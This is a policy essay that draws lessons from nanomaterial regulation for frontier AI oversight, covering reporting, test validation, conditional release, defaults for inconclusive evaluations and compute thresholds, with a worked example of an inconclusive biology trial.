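California got answers from 88 per cent of the nanotube organisations it wrote to, while fewer than one in five of the organisations the EPA approached volunteered any. France received tens of thousands of reports but could not use 90 per cent of the data on particle characteristics. This suggests that officials overseeing AI should send named developers the same questions, check the answers, and be able to order tests that nobody has run.

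On a reporting form for a biology evaluation, regulators could ask how many people took part, what tools the model had, whether its safeguards were switched on, and what result would have stopped the release. Outside reviewers have already written questions that would cover much of such a form. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions about specific parts of its February risk report. A regulator could ask every developer the most useful of these.

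Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research AI systems do themselves, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. These would be useful to report, but a company that writes the reporting requirements also decides what they leave out.

Checking is the weakest part of current law. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group ARI complains that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Spot checks would help. If a developer reports 200 test results and 20 are wrong, officials who rerun 20 at random have about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one error. They would need access to the model and enough computing power, whereas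 an inspector checking a nanomaterial in France would need a sample of the powder.

The power to order tests matters because participants in EPA's voluntary program and California's nanotube producers could not hand over studies that nobody had done. But having the power is not enough. France's ministry, for example, had never used its right to demand hazard data. A legislature could require the regulator to use the power by a set date or publish its reasons for not using it.

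A difference between the two industries weakens this inference. Many nanomaterials firms had no hazard data, but frontier developers run thousands of tests and can choose which to present. A letter asking for "all available information" might bring officials a large volume of results they could not interpret. Fixed questions and access to the underlying records would therefore matter more for AI than they did for nanotubes.

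Developers might also respond by writing less down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about documents in which an engineer describes a possible defect, because an opposing lawyer may later use them in court. If officials could collect only existing records, a company would be safest running fewer tests. The power to order new tests removes much of that advantage, because a company ordered to run a test would break the law if it had no result to hand over.

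### Test methods

The OECD's shared testing programme eventually produced usable methods, but many were unfinished when the EU began to require data on nanoforms in 2020. Some firms therefore filed explanations instead of results. This suggests that governments should fund AI test methods now and compare their results across laboratories before test scores have legal consequences.

Suppose three laboratories test the same model on the same tasks, each using its own prompts and tools, and report success rates of 22, 41 and 58 per cent. If the law restricts models that score above 40, whether this model is restricted depends on which laboratory the developer chooses. Comparing laboratories' results on the same model would reveal this problem before it reached court. Such comparisons would work best for automated tests, which laboratories can repeat thousands of times. Trials with people vary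 so much by chance that two laboratories might get widely different results even if neither made a mistake.

One reason test results disagree is that testers allow different amounts of computation. *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), examined 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks and found that the longer a task took a person, the more text an AI agent generally had to process to solve it. A fixed limit on computation therefore affects the longest tasks first, and a model may fail them only because it reached the limit. Two laboratories with different limits would measure different abilities, much as two toxicologists who used different surfactants tested different materials.

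According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), experts lack consensus on the reproducibility of capability assessments and on how to draw conclusions from them about the real world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". Even so, Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits. If a test is poor, an auditor can confirm little beyond the fact that the developer ran it properly.

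An OECD guideline can stay useful for decades, but a set of AI tasks may be too easy within a year, so governments would waste money validating a particular list of questions. They would do better to validate the procedure: how testers elicit a model's abilities, how many attempts they allow and how they report uncertainty. Laboratories could then replace the questions without repeating the validation.

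Waiting for validated tests could become another excuse for delay. In 2023 Toner and Fist, who ran workshops on frontier AI regulation for two Washington research centres, thought it premature to write particular tests into law because no agreed set existed. They suggested that developers first report which assessments they ran, and that regulators turn the better ones into requirements over time. That is sensible, but in the meantime officials can also treat a model's success at a dangerous task in an unvalidated test as reason enough to ask for safeguards. Developers should not be able to use a model's failure in such a test to avoid them.

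### Conditional release

EPA let a company sell carbon nanotubes on the condition that workers wore respirators and none were released to water. But the deadline for the required lung study was secret, and the order had so many exceptions that the study might never have arrived. This suggests that AI officials should choose controls that work without the missing measurement, and should publish when the data are due and what will happen if they are late.

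For a model, such controls include keeping the weights private, screening requests about dangerous biology, limiting detailed help to laboratories whose identity the developer has checked, and keeping records of use. These reduce exposure, as a respirator does. By contrast, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) suggests that the government approve models only if their developers adopt a safety policy and the models pass dangerous-capability evaluations. The first condition is workable, but the second depends on the measurement that is missing, because a pass means little if the test cannot rule out the danger.

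*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting earlier. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, then submit a structured argument that a run was acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually need approval in advance, as rocket launches do. Like EPA's nanotube applicants, a developer waiting for approval would have a strong reason to accept conditions. But officials would have to judge a model that does not yet exist.

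Conditions on one AI model lose their value faster than conditions on a nanotube, because other developers catch up. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the best open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. A two-year deadline for data would be useless at that pace, and officials would need the data within months.

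Restricting a model can be worthwhile even if a foreign competitor will give away a similar one six months later. In that time, software companies can fix many of the flaws the model can find, and officials can learn whether the danger is real. The case for a six-month restriction is much weaker in biology, where new defences such as vaccines take longer. If an equally capable model is already freely available, the regulator should be able to drop a condition that no longer protects anyone.

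### Defaults for inconclusive results

The EU lost in court when it labelled titanium dioxide powder a suspected carcinogen on the basis of a flawed assessment. But its ban on titanium dioxide as a food pigment survives, because the law behind the ban required only a finding that safety was unproven. This suggests that an AI rule for inconclusive results should not require officials to prove that a model is dangerous. If a developer cannot show that its model is below a danger threshold, it should have to apply the safeguards for models above it.

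A rule for inconclusive results would apply often. The Singapore document cites 2025 evaluations in which Google, Anthropic and OpenAI could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in their models. It also warns that most evaluations tend to underestimate the worst case.

People could lose more from a ban on a frontier model than from a ban on a white food pigment. Sweets can be made without the pigment, but a frontier model may be useful to millions of people for work unrelated to biology. Current tests also cannot prove that a model lacks an ability, so banning every model until its developer proved it safe would be close to a permanent ban. The default should be to require extra safeguards in the area of doubt, and to ban release only if no safeguard would work.

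Officials would also need a specific reason for concern. In the case of colloidal silver, the European Commission decided that missing data alone did not let it act. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) similarly holds that uncertainty cannot justify "broad, undifferentiated restrictions based on speculative claims alone". A partly successful biology trial would be a specific enough reason, but general worry about large models would not.

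Nobody can prove a negative, as developers may point out, so the rule has to state how much proof is enough. It could lift the safeguards once the top of a trial's 95 per cent confidence interval falls below the threshold. The developer would then know before the trial how many people to recruit.

### Proxy thresholds

REACH was still using the EU's 2011 size definition in 2025, three years after the Commission had replaced it. A manufacturer could also escape the definition by adding some coarse grains to a powder. This suggests that a compute threshold needs to expire on a set date unless officials renew it, and that the rules need a second way to cover a model.

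The European Commission can already revise the AI Act's threshold and designate models below it, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the Commission can also add benchmarks. California's officials can't do any of this without a new law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gave DeepSeek's latest models as an early example of what California's threshold misses. They fell below it, although US government testers had found them far easier to hijack than similar American models.

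Even counting the computation is difficult. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data, or to repeat part of a run that failed. Suppose the final run takes 8.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the data and the repeats take 10²⁵ each. The total is above California's threshold of 10²⁶ only if both count, so a developer near the threshold has a reason to argue that they don't. Toner and Fist point to a precedent in banking, where a duty to report transactions above $10,000 led people to split large payments into smaller ones.

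A review date would be less useful for AI than for nanomaterials, because new training methods keep changing what a given amount of computation can achieve, while particle geometry stays the same. The California Report therefore recommends that officials be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

One replacement is to define the frontier by comparison with other systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) covers systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests, so older models drop out automatically. It acknowledges that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one area and still score poorly overall. The second route would have to cover a biology model of that kind.

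Companies could object that a second route makes the law unpredictable, because an official might designate any model. Published criteria and a right to reply would reduce that risk. The consequences of designation also matter. Casper and colleagues argue that if a threshold only triggers registration, a mistake just means some paperwork for a company, and that is a good reason to accept a crude threshold for reporting. But officials should have some evidence about the model itself before they restrict its release.

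### An inconclusive biology evaluation

Suppose a developer called Alder plans to release a model in a month. Its safety framework requires strong biological safeguards if the model raises novices' success rate on a simulated laboratory task by at least 15 percentage points. In Alder's trial, 29 of 100 novices succeed with the model, compared with 20 of 100 without it. The rise is 9 points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 21.

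Alder cannot settle the matter before release. If a new trial with 400 people in each group found the same 9-point rise, the interval would run from about 3 to just under 15 points, which would be enough. The trial would take perhaps six months and, at an assumed $4,000 a person, cost $3.2 million.

| Instrument | What it would require | Who bears the cost | What officials would know a year later |
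|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Alder sends the full trial records now; officials check them and order the larger trial | Alder pays for the trial, taxpayers for the checks | A much better estimate of the rise, and how it compares with other developers' results |
| Test methods | A public laboratory repeats Alder's automated biology tests with its own prompts and tools | Taxpayers | How much the scores depend on who runs the tests |
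| Conditional release | Weights stay private; requests are screened; only approved laboratories get detailed help; trial results are due in six months | Alder, and biologists who have to apply for access | How many suspicious requests the safeguards blocked, and whether Alder met the deadline |
| Default | Alder treats the model as above the threshold until the interval falls below 15 | Alder and some of its customers | Whether the safeguards are still necessary |
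| Proxy threshold | Officials bring the model under the rules because of the trial, if its training compute does not | Mostly paperwork for Alder | Whether the compute threshold is missing models that need attention |

The default matters most in the first month, because it is the only rule that sets out what Alder must do before anyone knows more. California's current law has no such default.

The cost depends heavily on how much of the model the default covers. If Alder expects to earn $40 million a month, holding back the whole model for six months would delay $240 million in revenue. If detailed biology accounts for 3 per cent of that, restricting only biology would affect at most $7.2 million, plus the cost of checking laboratories. The public would also still benefit from the model's other capabilities.

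If, after six months, 112 of the 400 people with the model succeed and 80 of the 400 without it do, the rise is 8 percentage points, with an interval of about 2 to 14, and Alder can relax the safeguards. If 140 succeed with the model, the rise is 15 points and the safeguards stay. If Alder misses the deadline, the approved laboratories lose their access too, which gives Alder's customers a reason to complain to Alder. Officials then learn little about the model, but the public is no longer exposed to a risk Alder has failed to measure.

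By then Alder may have replaced the model, so the result would be most useful as a baseline for its successors. If the next model does much better on the same automated tests, officials would have reason to order another trial. They would still not know whether someone who succeeded in a simulation could make a real weapon.

### Delay and the advantage of large firms

Alder's customers would include biologists with good intentions. A vaccine researcher who has to wait three weeks for access loses time, and patients may too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that policies based on limited evidence can be harmful. This risk is the best argument for narrow conditions with short deadlines, but a weaker argument against reporting, which need not delay a release.

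A $3.2 million trial would also be much harder on a small company than a large one. It would cost less than 1 per cent of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but almost a third of the money held by a start-up with $10 million. A duty to prove safety could therefore push small AI developers out of the market, as it can push out cosmetics with small sales.

In October 2026 a draft federal bill written by Anthropic, with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, circulated in Washington. The investor David Sacks warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, since more start-ups will cross any fixed threshold as computing gets cheaper. AI safety advocates also attacked the leaked bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder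 to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it, as Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

A definition that moves with the frontier would spare most small companies, because their models are usually well behind it. But exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, because a start-up's specialised biology model could be more dangerous than a large company's chatbot.

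It would be better to make the evidence cheaper. Governments could pay for trials by small developers whose models give specific cause for concern, or let several companies share a trial, as some sellers of colloidal silver could have done. AI models are rarely as similar as those sellers' products, but developers could still share the most expensive parts of a trial, such as the simulated laboratory, the trained supervisors and the control group of novices who work without a model.
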